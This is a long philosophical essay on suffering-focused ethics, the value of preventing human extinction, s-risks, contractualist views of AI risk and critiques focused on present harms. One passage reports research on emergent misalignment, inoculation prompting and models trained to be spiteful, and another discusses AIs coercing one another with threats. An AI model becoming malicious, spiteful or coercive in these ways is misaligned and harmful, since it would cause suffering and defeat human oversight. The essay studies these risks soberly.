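Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Knutsson and Vinding (2024) explain in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* that the main concern is usually severe suffering, not mild discomfort. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the worst possible outcomes of advanced AI, says in *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) that most of these views are pluralist, meaning that they put suffering first but hold that other things matter too.

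Negative utilitarianism is the best-known branch of the family. Toby Ord, who rejects it, distinguishes four forms.

- On the absolute form, only suffering counts.
- On the lexical form, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can make up for any suffering, however slight.
- On the lexical threshold form, happiness can make up for mild suffering, but some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can.
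- On the weak form, there is an exchange rate, and it favours preventing suffering.

These are minority views, though the Center for Reducing Suffering, a non-profit that promotes suffering-focused ethics, lists several academics who come close to them in its *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. One, J. W. N. Watkins, called himself "sort of negative utilitarian".

One argument for giving suffering special weight starts from what philosophers call the very repugnant conclusion. In one hypothetical world, a billion people have perfect lives, each worth 100 units of well-being. In a second, ten billion people live in torment at −100 units each, and another 1.2 trillion have lives barely worth living, at one unit each. The first world adds up to 100 billion units and the second to 200 billion, so the total view ranks the second higher.

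Weak negative utilitarianism has the same problem. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, another ten trillion barely good lives make the second world better again. A threshold avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose that no amount of happiness can make up for pain of intensity 100, but enough happiness can make up for any amount of pain of intensity 99. Then sparing one person pain of intensity 100 is better than sparing a million people pain of intensity 99. People who reject fanaticism have a similar problem with tiny differences in probability.

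### Benatar's table

The philosopher David Benatar defends antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues for it by comparing a person's existence with her never existing.

| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

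Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Never existing is therefore better than existing, because it avoids pain and deprives nobody of pleasure. He concludes that every birth harms the child if her life contains any pain, however good her life is.

The table would explain why many people think it is wrong to create miserable people but don't think we have a duty to create happy ones. It also fits with how few people are sad that nobody is enjoying life on Mars.

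The bottom row is harder to accept. If pleasure is good and its absence is merely not bad, existing seems better than not existing in that row, and a great deal of pleasure might outweigh a little pain. Benatar replies by analogy that someone who often falls ill is lucky if she recovers quickly, but someone who never falls ill is no worse off without that ability. The analogy works only if pleasure, like a quick recovery, is valuable as a remedy for something bad. Most people think music and friendship are good even for someone who wasn't suffering without them.

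Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity died out, which makes him a pro-extinctionist in Torres's classification. But he accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children, and he would allow some births if they made life bearable for the last generations. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2022) doubts that antinatalism is a good way to reduce suffering. One reason for doubt is that antinatalism appeals mostly to people who care about suffering. If they have fewer children, a larger share of the next generation will have parents who care less about it.

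### When does saving humanity become bad?

Whether reducing the risk of extinction does good or harm can depend on how much weight a person gives to suffering. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if humanity survives, the future will contain 1,000 units of happiness and 50 of suffering. If a unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, survival is worth 1,000 − 50w. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point changes the expected value of the future by a hundredth of that amount, which is a gain if w is below 20 and a loss if it is above 20.

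This calculation assumes that extinction leaves an empty universe, but wild animals would probably outlive us, and aliens or AIs might settle the galaxies in our place. Suppose, for simplicity, that these beings would enjoy nothing. If they would suffer 30 units, survival adds only 20 units of suffering, and the break-even weight rises to 50. If they would suffer 60 units, survival reduces total suffering. In that case, the more weight someone gives to suffering, the more she should want humanity to survive.

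The table shows the gain from lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

| Weight on suffering | Extinction leaves no suffering | Extinction leaves 30 units | Extinction leaves 60 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 100 | −40 | −10 | 20 |

An absolute negative utilitarian ignores the 1,000 units of happiness, so she only needs to know whether more than 50 units of suffering would remain after extinction. For everyone else, the weight of suffering against happiness is hard to set because nobody has a common scale for the two. A figure like 20 means little unless we know which pleasures and pains it compares.

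### Farmed and wild animals

Counting animals increases the suffering we should expect in the future, which matters even to people who give suffering no extra weight. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that for every human there are three or four farmed land animals, 13 farmed fish, 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders.

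Some people think that animals on factory farms probably have lives that aren't worth living. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) cites an agricultural economist and an animal welfare specialist who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. Both gave beef cattle a positive score (6 and 2) and hens in cages a very negative one (−8 and −7). They disagreed most about chickens raised for meat, which the economist rated at 3 and the welfare specialist at −8. Wild animals may not do much better, because most small species have huge numbers of offspring that die young and often painfully.

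Whether total welfare would be positive if humanity survived depends on how much weight small animals get compared with people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilisation like ours settles space. The result was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals far more weight. If a million creatures each have a millionth as many neurons as a human, together they count as one person under the first rule and as a thousand under the second. Nobody knows whether either rule is right, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that changing their other assumptions could also reverse the result.

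Human expansion might not mean more animals. Plant-based or lab-grown meat may replace animal farming, and people have so far reduced the number of wild animals by destroying their habitats. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* points out that wild animals could be worse off if humans died out and left nature intact.

Anthony DiGiovanni thinks this is one of the best reasons for suffering-focused people to want humanity to survive, but that the possible scale of space settlement outweighs it. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that humans would spread wildlife, or simulations of it, across the equivalent of a million Earths. That adds one Earth's worth of expected wild-animal suffering, so abolishing all such suffering on our own planet would only offset it. The arithmetic is right, but it relies on a tiny chance of a vast outcome, and anyone who distrusts such reasoning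 when it favours survival should distrust it here too.

### Brauner and Grosse-Holz against DiGiovanni

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by how well lives go. DiGiovanni published a long critique of their argument in 2021.

Their argument depends most on what the people or AIs who control the future will want. They might share the values we would hold after long reflection, care about things we find neutral, or want exactly what we would find bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the last possibility very unlikely because far more people are kind than sadistic. So they expect that anyone who deliberately creates minds to have a certain experience will usually make them happy, and that suffering will arise mostly as a side effect, as it does in farming. They think the deliberately created happiness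 could well outweigh this suffering.

DiGiovanni replies that this doesn't help if happiness can't make up for extreme suffering. He also expects the values that favour spreading to spread furthest, whether or not the resulting lives are good. The growth of factory farming has greatly increased the suffering humans cause since 1921, though someone at the time might have predicted that moral progress would prevent this.

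He has another argument for people who don't put suffering first. Many longtermists think that a really good future needs many ingredients, such as freedom, love and discovery, and loses most of its value if one is missing. But pain alone is enough to make a future very bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a world of intense but mindless pleasure would not be very good, while a world of intense physical pain would be terrible. If Hurka is right, futures that narrowly miss the ideal could contain little good to offset their suffering. A hedonist can reject this argument, because she thinks a world of intense mindless pleasure would be very good.

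Both sides agree on the weakness of one popular argument for survival, that humanity should survive for now and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Descendants wise enough to hold back for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, and in the worst futures the people or AIs in charge would never consider the question. In a model where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that leaving the decision to descendants adds only 0.07.

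They give more weight to the possibility that others would settle space if humanity disappeared. Aliens, or a new civilisation descended from other animals on Earth, would probably share fewer of our values, so even someone who expects humans to do harm may prefer that they survive. DiGiovanni argues that if others would settle space with probability p and cause x times as much suffering as humans, human survival reduces expected suffering only if p × x is greater than one. If p is 25 per cent, the others would have to cause more than four times as much suffering as humans, and he sees no good evidence that they would.

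*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* uses a much higher figure. On certain assumptions about decision theory, it estimates that other civilisations would take over at least 84 per cent of the resources humanity would have used. They would then need to be only about 19 per cent worse than us for our survival to reduce suffering. If they were about as good as us, a hypothesis the post also considers, our survival would add a little suffering.

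Humans might also find suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to aims we would endorse as to opposite ones, and calculate that these agents could well relieve more suffering than they cause. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most, which reverses the result. Both ratios are guesses, so the calculation gives little support to either side.

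The last premise is that work to prevent extinction has side effects that should make the future better, since it often makes smaller catastrophes less likely and encourages countries to cooperate. DiGiovanni replies that people who want more cooperation should promote it directly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a disaster with misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone than to leave survivors, so the point about smaller catastrophes gives little support to AI safety work.

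The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that most targeted work against extinction looks unexciting or neutral to someone with a settled and very suffering-focused view. DiGiovanni accepts that reducing extinction risk is probably good for utilitarians who don't give suffering much more weight than happiness. He claims that reducing the risk is not robustly positive, which is a weaker claim than that it is negative, and he doesn't recommend raising the risk.

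### Would these views justify destroying the world?

If the future looks bad enough, it may seem that someone should bring about extinction. If only suffering counts, someone who could kill everyone painlessly ought to do it, even if everyone's life were wonderful apart from an occasional stubbed toe. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this implication as an objection to his own theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart made the objection in English in 1958.

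Knutsson argues that this is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, because that view has a similar problem. Suppose ten billion people live in paradise at 100 units of well-being each, and somebody could painlessly kill them all and replace them with ten billion others at 101 units each. A traditional utilitarian would have to approve. Knutsson finds this more objectionable because killing to prevent suffering, unlike killing people to make room for happier ones, at least resembles things many people accept, such as putting down a badly injured animal.

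Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, grants that many common objections apply to both theories, and has looked for new ones that apply only to the negative kind. In its *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that his new cases also have counterparts, which are worse. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead changes the theory, basing it on needs, including the need not to suffer, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

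Knutsson's comparison of negative and traditional utilitarianism is a good reply to a traditional utilitarian, but not to someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed. That person can reject both theories because they can permit violating that right.

Nearly everyone who prioritizes reducing suffering rejects violence. Those with pluralist views can say that murder is wrong no matter how much suffering it prevents. The researcher Lukas Gloor, for example, thinks morality is partly about care and partly about respecting other people's life goals, and most people's goals depend on the world continuing.

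Another reason not to try to cause extinction is that anyone trying to reduce suffering needs help from people with different values, most of whom want humanity to survive. Attacking what they care about most would discredit the cause and could start the kind of conflict that leads to terrible suffering. The outcome would also be highly uncertain. A failed attempt could leave a poorer and crueller civilisation, and a successful one would leave wild animals behind and perhaps let somebody worse settle the galaxies. The moral theory behind the attempt might also be wrong.

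Cooperation and uncertainty are practical reasons against killing everyone, and a philosopher can always invent a case in which they don't apply. Knutsson is not satisfied by the reply that a good utilitarian would train herself never to kill, because utilitarianism would still count killing everyone as right in some cases. Rights rule it out in principle, but someone who thinks that only suffering matters can't appeal to them.

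### Preventing the worst futures instead

Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. He estimates that a view qualifies if it treats preventing extreme suffering as roughly 100 or even 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. Someone who gives suffering only twice the weight of happiness would probably have much the same priorities as a traditional utilitarian.

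People with downside-focused views usually work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any that has occurred so far. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* gives four examples: a permanent global dictatorship, sadists with advanced technology, AI systems that threaten and retaliate against one another, and the mass exploitation of artificial beings that can suffer. It counts these as s-risks only if the suffering would be astronomical, for instance because it spread to other planets.

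Gloor explains this priority using two scenarios, which we illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that life continues as it is now, on Earth alone, and a 10 per cent chance that space settlers create as much suffering as a million Earths. Turning the first scenario into a paradise would prevent, in expectation, a tenth of one Earth's suffering. Reducing the chance of the second by one percentage point would prevent 10,000 Earths' worth. Gloor would welcome a paradise, but thinks people who put suffering first can do more good by preventing the worst futures.

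Gloor is much less enthusiastic about preventing nuclear war and pandemics. He thinks there is an 80 to 93 per cent chance that such a catastrophe would only delay space settlement, since the survivors would rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would make settlement, and the s-risks it brings, somewhat more likely. It would also make the world more stable, which lowers those risks. He tentatively thinks the harm slightly outweighs the benefit.

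*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* repeats a comparison of preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some outcomes are s-risks. People who disagree about whether to work on preventing extinction can still agree to make s-risks less likely.

### Can AI alignment prevent s-risks?

Gloor is more positive about AI safety, because an AI that killed everyone might settle space and create huge numbers of minds, as workers or in detailed simulations of evolution. If it didn't care about suffering, it would accept any amount for the slightest advantage. An AI that did care could avoid much of this suffering by running fewer simulations or using slightly less efficient designs. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that preventing extinction by misaligned AI is probably good, even by the standards of people who put suffering first. DiGiovanni is less sure, and suggests very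 tentatively that a misaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

Alignment work could also make some s-risks worse if it almost succeeds. An AI trying to create as many happy minds as possible might create the minds but fail to make them happy. An AI's owners might give it a hateful ideology, or a definition of suffering that leaves out animals and simple digital minds. And if an AI cares about people, a hostile AI can coerce it by threatening to hurt them.

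For these reasons, Gloor recommends alignment methods that don't fail disastrously. He thinks early systems should be easy to correct and have limited effects on the world, and that nobody should try to give them a complete set of human values. He expects alignment work to be neutral or slightly good from a downside-focused perspective if researchers pay little attention to these dangers, and very good if researchers take the dangers seriously.

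The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes two main projects of this kind, one of which is about malicious personalities in language models. Researchers at the Center helped show that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can become malicious much more generally, which they call emergent misalignment. They then led work on inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples so that the model is less likely to adopt it when nobody asks. They were also testing whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful. This matters for s-risks because a spiteful AI might cause suffering on purpose, whereas an indifferent one would do so only as a side effect.

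The other project is about conflict between AIs. It concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how AIs bargain that leave no side worse off. For example, two AIs might agree that if negotiations fail, they will replace any threatened attack with a harmless substitute that affects the bargaining in the same way. The Center had started to draft policies on this for AI companies.

The field is very small. For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to raise $400,000, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked for $200,000. Both organisations admit that it is hard to know what helps. The Center for Reducing Suffering says participants in its introductory course on s-risks may reasonably conclude that these risks are too unlikely or too hard to influence to be a top priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying how its projects could backfire,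 including cases in which promoting safe Pareto improvements would make AIs less likely to use them. So a donor who puts suffering first might still prefer to fund campaigns against factory farming, where she has a much better chance of seeing whether her money helps.

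## What do duties, rights and fair agreement imply?

Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give her organs to five others, even though five lives are worth more than one. Views that explain this by rights or duties start from what people owe one another rather than from which outcome has the most value. On these views, the usual argument for prioritizing existential risk is incomplete. Even if humanity's survival would be by far the best outcome, someone still has to show who is obliged to work for it and who should bear the burden.

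One such view is contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no affected person could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, not because it makes the world worse in general. Contractualists also compare objections one at a time instead of adding them up.

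### Who could object to extinction?

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would stop people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can count only the last two, because people who are never created can't object to anything, and the end of civilisation gives nobody grounds for complaint unless it affects their own life.

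An AI that killed everyone would therefore wrong eight billion people. A pollutant that made everyone sterile would wrong those who wanted children, and would leave the last generation to grow old with nobody to look after them. But if everyone freely chose to have no children and accepted the consequences, humanity would end without anyone being wronged. A narrow person-affecting view of value has similar implications, though contractualists also care about who imposes a harm and whether that person can justify it to the victim.

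Eight billion deaths can still be worse than one when objections are compared one at a time. Scanlon and the philosopher Frances Kamm both argue that when everyone faces the same harm, people should save the larger group. But this approach does not count the 10¹⁶ future lives.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reject the premise that merely possible people have no claim to be created. If existing can be good for a person, as Parfit suggested, perhaps she has some claim to exist. The claim would have to be weak, or nearly every couple who decided against another child would do serious wrong. And if contractualists still compare claims one at a time, a quadrillion weak claims can't outweigh one strong one, so accepting such claims would not restore the argument from the astronomical number of possible future people.

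### Reasons to want humanity to continue

Many people are sure that extinction would be a tragedy, but Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that they agree much less about why. Some philosophers have looked for reasons that don't depend on the happiness of possible people.

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who worried about the growing power of technology, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people must not destroy the possibility of genuinely human life in the future. Humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility for what they do, so without them there would be no morality in the physical world. Jonas also thought that people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity. That would forbid the launch of superintelligence that Bostrom considers, even if it raised everyone's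 life expectancy.

The rule is hard to apply when every option is dangerous. If humanity needed advanced AI to survive engineered pandemics, refusing to build it would also be a gamble, and people would have to compare the probabilities after all. Jonas's reason may also fail to favour humans over AIs, because if AIs could take moral responsibility, morality would survive our replacement.

Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures are. As Fanciullo explains in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, Frick thinks that anyone who responds properly to this value will be disposed to ensure humanity's survival. On this view, people have a reason to prevent extinction but not to create as many people as possible, just as someone who values a cathedral can want to preserve it without wanting copies of it.

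Fanciullo argues against adding such values to the value of people's welfare, because he thinks the two will inevitably conflict. Suppose everyone born after 2100 would be miserable. If humanity is valuable whatever its members' lives are like, there is some reason to create these people anyway. Frick could reply that only a flourishing humanity has this value, but his view would then depend partly on welfare.

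Utilitarians have a related problem. Owen Clifton, in a paper that Queen's University summarises, points out that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, much as in Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Yet losing the utopia seems a much greater tragedy.

In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns discusses the ambiguity of the word "humanity", which also matters for Frick's view. If the species is what is valuable, an AI that kept a few thousand people in comfortable captivity would preserve it, but if it is a self-governing civilisation, AI could destroy it without killing anyone.

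Samuel Scheffler starts from the interests of people already alive. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. In another version, everyone becomes infertile and nobody dies early. He expects many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone, and even music and scholarship might seem less worthwhile. He concludes that people rely on others living after them far more than they realise. He also thinks valuing something normally involves wanting it to last.

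If Scheffler is right, living people have a personal stake in humanity's future, and a contractualist can count it. But part of that stake depends on their knowing what is coming. A sudden catastrophe that nobody foresaw would kill people and defeat their hopes, but it wouldn't make their lives less meaningful beforehand. The effect may also be weaker when the end is far off. Few people despair on learning that the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable, so most projects may need only the next few centuries to seem worthwhile.

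### Many small risks against one certain death

Contractualists can also reject the way the standard case adds up small reductions in risk. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) describes a driverless train heading towards an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but this would make all the passengers very late. It seems wrong to let the man die, even if there are so many passengers that their combined inconvenience is a greater harm than his death. One explanation is that no single person suffers the combined inconvenience, whereas the man loses his life.

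In her main case, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save the lives of ten patients or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that chance. In expectation, the research saves 50 lives and the treatment saves ten.

But each patient would escape almost certain death, while each of the 100 million gains only a one in two million reduction in risk. If Arthur compares their claims individually, he must treat the patients. Some philosophers let weaker claims add up if they are close enough in strength to the strongest claim, so that saving ten people from quadriplegia could outweigh saving one from death. Curran thinks these tiny risks are not close enough. She imagines Harry, who can save a choking child only by crossing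 a road, at a very small risk of being hit by a car. He ought to cross, so he can't treat his own tiny risk as a serious reason not to save the child.

The case for Arthur's patients is weaker if fairness means choosing without knowing who you will be. Someone equally likely to be any of the people involved would have about a one in ten million chance of being a patient. The treatment would therefore lower her risk of death by one in ten million, and the research would lower it by about five times as much, so she should choose the research. Curran could reply that the patients do know who they are, and that Arthur has to justify his choice to them.

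Arthur might tell them that somebody will die if he doesn't fund the research, even though he can't say who. This would be a good reply if the 100 million people faced independent risks, as they might from an ordinary disease, because halving the risk would then almost certainly save about 50 of them. But an AI catastrophe would kill all of them or none, so there is a 99.99995 per cent chance that the research saves nobody. Curran concludes that the claims in favour of it are very weak from this perspective too.

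We can apply her reasoning to the donor with $1 billion, who can either save 200,000 lives through health programmes or lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 10,000. Suppose the health programmes protect 40 million children.

| | Health programmes | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Fall in each person's risk of death | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of saving anyone | almost certain | 1 in 10,000 |

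A donor who adds up expected lives should choose AI safety, while one who compares individual claims should choose the health programmes, using either of the last two rows. But the middle row also raises a problem for the health programmes. A patient who will certainly die without an expensive operation has a much stronger individual claim than a child whose risk falls by one in 200. If only the fall in each person's risk matters, the donor should pay for such operations first, even if they save far fewer people.

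In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran takes up a harder objection. A volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing a city of ten million people. A government can pay either for engineering work that removes the danger or for treatment that will save one patient, Donald. Most people would think the government ought to do the engineering work, which saves an expected 5,000 lives, but comparing claims individually seems to favour Donald.

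She suggests two ways for contractualists to avoid this result. The first is to judge a whole programme of disaster prevention. Over many years and many places, some disasters will almost certainly happen, so the programme can be expected to save lives even if most of its projects never do. She admits that one drawback is that a useless project could be justified by the useful ones around it. The second is to look at where the uncertainty comes from. People don't know whether the volcano will erupt, but they do know that evacuation plans work. With dangers in the far future, they don't know whether anything they do now will help.

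AI safety fits neither description neatly. Nobody has a tested method for controlling a system much more capable than people, so the doubt is partly about whether the work will succeed. But many specialists expect the danger within decades, and some put the risk far above 0.05 per cent. If the risk were 10 per cent and an international agreement could halve it, the agreement would lower the risk of death for everyone alive by five percentage points, ten times the reduction for each child in the health programmes. Curran accepts that claims become stronger when an intervention makes a significant difference to the probability of harm. Her argument is therefore strongest against a small gift judged alone and much weaker against a large joint effort, and people disagree about which of these a donor should consider.

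Longtermists such as Greaves and MacAskill also argue that when enough is at stake, failing to do the most good becomes wrong, even if people are normally free to do less. A critic of aggregation would say this assumes what it needs to prove, because the stakes are enormous only if benefits to different people are added up. Curran doesn't claim that the critics have won, but suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently require saving the man from the train and also permit work on catastrophic risks.

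### Constraints and aims

A constraint limits what a person may do, while an aim is something she should try to bring about. Everyone has a duty not to drive drunk, but few people think everyone has a duty to campaign against it.

Someone can hold that no company may expose eight billion people to a risk of death without their consent, yet deny that everyone else must make reducing that risk their priority. A 1 per cent risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. It is also large for each person, since a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country faces the same risk from all ordinary causes combined over about 14 years. She can object to that on her own behalf, without appealing to future generations or adding her claim to anyone else's.

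The constraint can't forbid every risk that people haven't agreed to. A new flight path creates a small chance that a plane will crash and kill an islander who never flies. Curran uses this example to show why contractualists have to discount unlikely harms, since otherwise the islanders' objections would rule out air travel. A defensible constraint therefore needs a risk threshold, and people will disagree about where it lies. A 1 per cent chance of death for everyone on Earth, with no way to opt out, surely exceeds it unless something else justifies the risk.

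If a successful launch would give everyone centuries of healthy life, each person might expect to gain from accepting a 1 per cent risk, and some contractualists could say that nobody can reasonably reject it. Someone who insists on actual consent will reply that a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however much the operation would benefit her. But requiring everyone's consent would let one person veto the technology for eight billion others. Democratic approval is a more realistic substitute, as it is for nuclear power stations, and a company that decides alone doesn't have it. Even with that approval, people in other countries would share the danger without having a vote.

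Constraints also matter to the argument that a careful company should build dangerous AI before a careless rival does. Suppose the rival would create a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and the careful company can prevent this by launching first, which would create an 8 per cent risk. If reducing risk is only an aim, the company should launch, because that reduces expected deaths by 160 million. Under a strict constraint, the company may not impose an 8 per cent risk on everyone to stop someone else from imposing a larger one, just as a person may not kill one stranger to stop a murderer from killing two.

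Contractualists might side with the company here, since everyone's risk would fall. But people could reasonably demand a rule that stops both companies, and they have good reason to distrust a company's own estimate of how careful it is.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a statement of Catholic teaching on AI that Pope Francis approved, treats AI risk largely as a matter of constraints. It accepts that the possible threat to humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but calls deliberate misuse by people more immediate and pressing. It asks for a clear stand against all uses of technology that inherently threaten human life and dignity, and repeats Francis's view that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. These demands don't depend on how many people might live in the future. They also don't settle whether a company may build an AI that is meant to help people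 but might kill them, because that depends on what counts as an inherent threat.

This tradition includes concern for future people. Word on Fire, a Catholic media organisation, reports that Leo XIV (2026) asks in *Magnifica Humanitas* whether technologies help people become more humane "while respecting our common home and future generations". A duty to respect future generations does not necessarily require making them as numerous as possible.

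### Developers, governments and donors

The constraint applies most directly to developers, because they create the danger. Safety research at an AI company is therefore more like fitting filters to a chemical plant's chimney than giving to charity. The company owes it to the people it endangers, and can't make up for neglecting it by donating to hospitals. If the company can't reduce the risk to a level that people could reasonably accept, it must not launch the system, even if holding back ruins the business. Investors and senior staff share some of this responsibility, since they choose to take part.

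Governments have a duty to protect people from wrongs by others, so they have reason to enforce the constraint by law. They don't first have to show that AI risk matters more than healthcare or education, just as the police don't have to show that murder is society's worst problem before they investigate a murder. A government that builds dangerous AI itself is bound by the same constraint as a company.

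An ordinary donor has not put anyone in danger. Many duty-based views, including Immanuel Kant's, require people to help others but largely let them choose whom to help and how. On these views, she may give to AI safety, a hospital or people in poverty, though people in poverty may have a stronger claim for reasons of justice. Curran's argument suggests that giving to AI safety could even be wrong if the same money would certainly save people who are dying now. That is hard to accept, since few would blame a donor who paid to protect the city from the volcano.

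Special obligations to family also have different implications for donors and governments. At the rate assumed for the $1 billion gift, a mother who gave $1,000 to AI safety would lower her child's risk of death by one in ten billion. Almost anything else she bought for the child would do more good. But if 100 million parents each gave $1,000, and the money remained equally effective, every child's risk would fall by a full percentage point. Each mother could therefore reasonably vote for a tax to fund AI safety, even though it would be foolish for her to pay for it alone.

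Obligations to compatriots can give a government a strong reason to reduce existential risk from AI even if it ignores everyone abroad. A 1 per cent risk of killing all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States amounts to 3.4 million expected American deaths. But a government loyal to its citizens might also take the risk if winning a race to advanced AI would bring them most of the benefits. A government's right to favour its citizens when giving help doesn't include a right to endanger foreigners for their sake. On a rights-based view, people outside the United States, who make up 95 per cent of humanity, could object to that race even if every American had voted for it.

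## Should present injustice and poverty come first?

Some people already have reason to object to how companies and governments use AI. Border agencies use it to watch migrants, companies hire workers to filter disturbing material out of its outputs, and developers train systems on artists' work without paying them. Some critics say the focus on extinction neglects these people and helps the companies responsible. Others say this focus takes money that could save lives today, mostly in poor countries. People often make both complaints at once, but the first is about justice and the second is about opportunity cost, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

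### Harms that already have victims

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, named after their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. They wrote that the letter focused on imaginary dangers and addressed none of the real ones. The real dangers they listed were worker exploitation, data theft to make products that enrich a few companies, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

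Gebru and colleagues' argument was largely about responsibility. They held the builders of AI systems accountable, and objected that talk of powerful digital minds makes the system itself look like the culprit. They wanted laws forcing companies to document their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted migrants, artists, gig workers and people traumatised by filtering content to have a say in the rules. They denied that ever-larger systems are inevitable, since companies choose to build them for profit.

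Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, has since sharpened the charge. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that AI leaders' warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her view that the result is "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She says the companies lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing law.

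The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Lennard (2026) points out this timing in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms that everyone can already see.

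Hardly anyone who worries about extinction denies these harms. The companies may well benefit from the warnings, but they could benefit whether or not the warnings are true. A tobacco company benefits from publicising the danger of radon, and radon does cause lung cancer. Companies can also profit from playing down a danger, and many of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction don't run AI companies. Gebru also rejects the prediction, but that is a dispute about facts.

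The point about who writes the rules is stronger, and people who fear a catastrophe can accept it. The digital rights group Fight for the Future has campaigned for years against the use of AI in surveillance and war. In *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director says nobody should trust the industry to regulate itself, but people should believe it when it says the technology is dangerous. She wants strict rules that make companies answer for harm they have already done and prevent future harm.

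Justice can give present victims a claim to money that doesn't depend on how much good it would do elsewhere. If a company has underpaid its content filterers by $10 million, it owes them that money, even if spending it on safety research would save more lives in expectation. The company must pay this debt first, but that doesn't determine where a donor who has wronged nobody should give.

### The TESCREAL argument

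Gebru and Torres trace both the hope for superintelligent AI and the fear of it to a set of overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains the less familiar ones. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect an AI to improve itself until it far surpasses humanity. Cosmists want to settle space and re-engineer the universe, and rationalists try to make their thinking as rational as possible.

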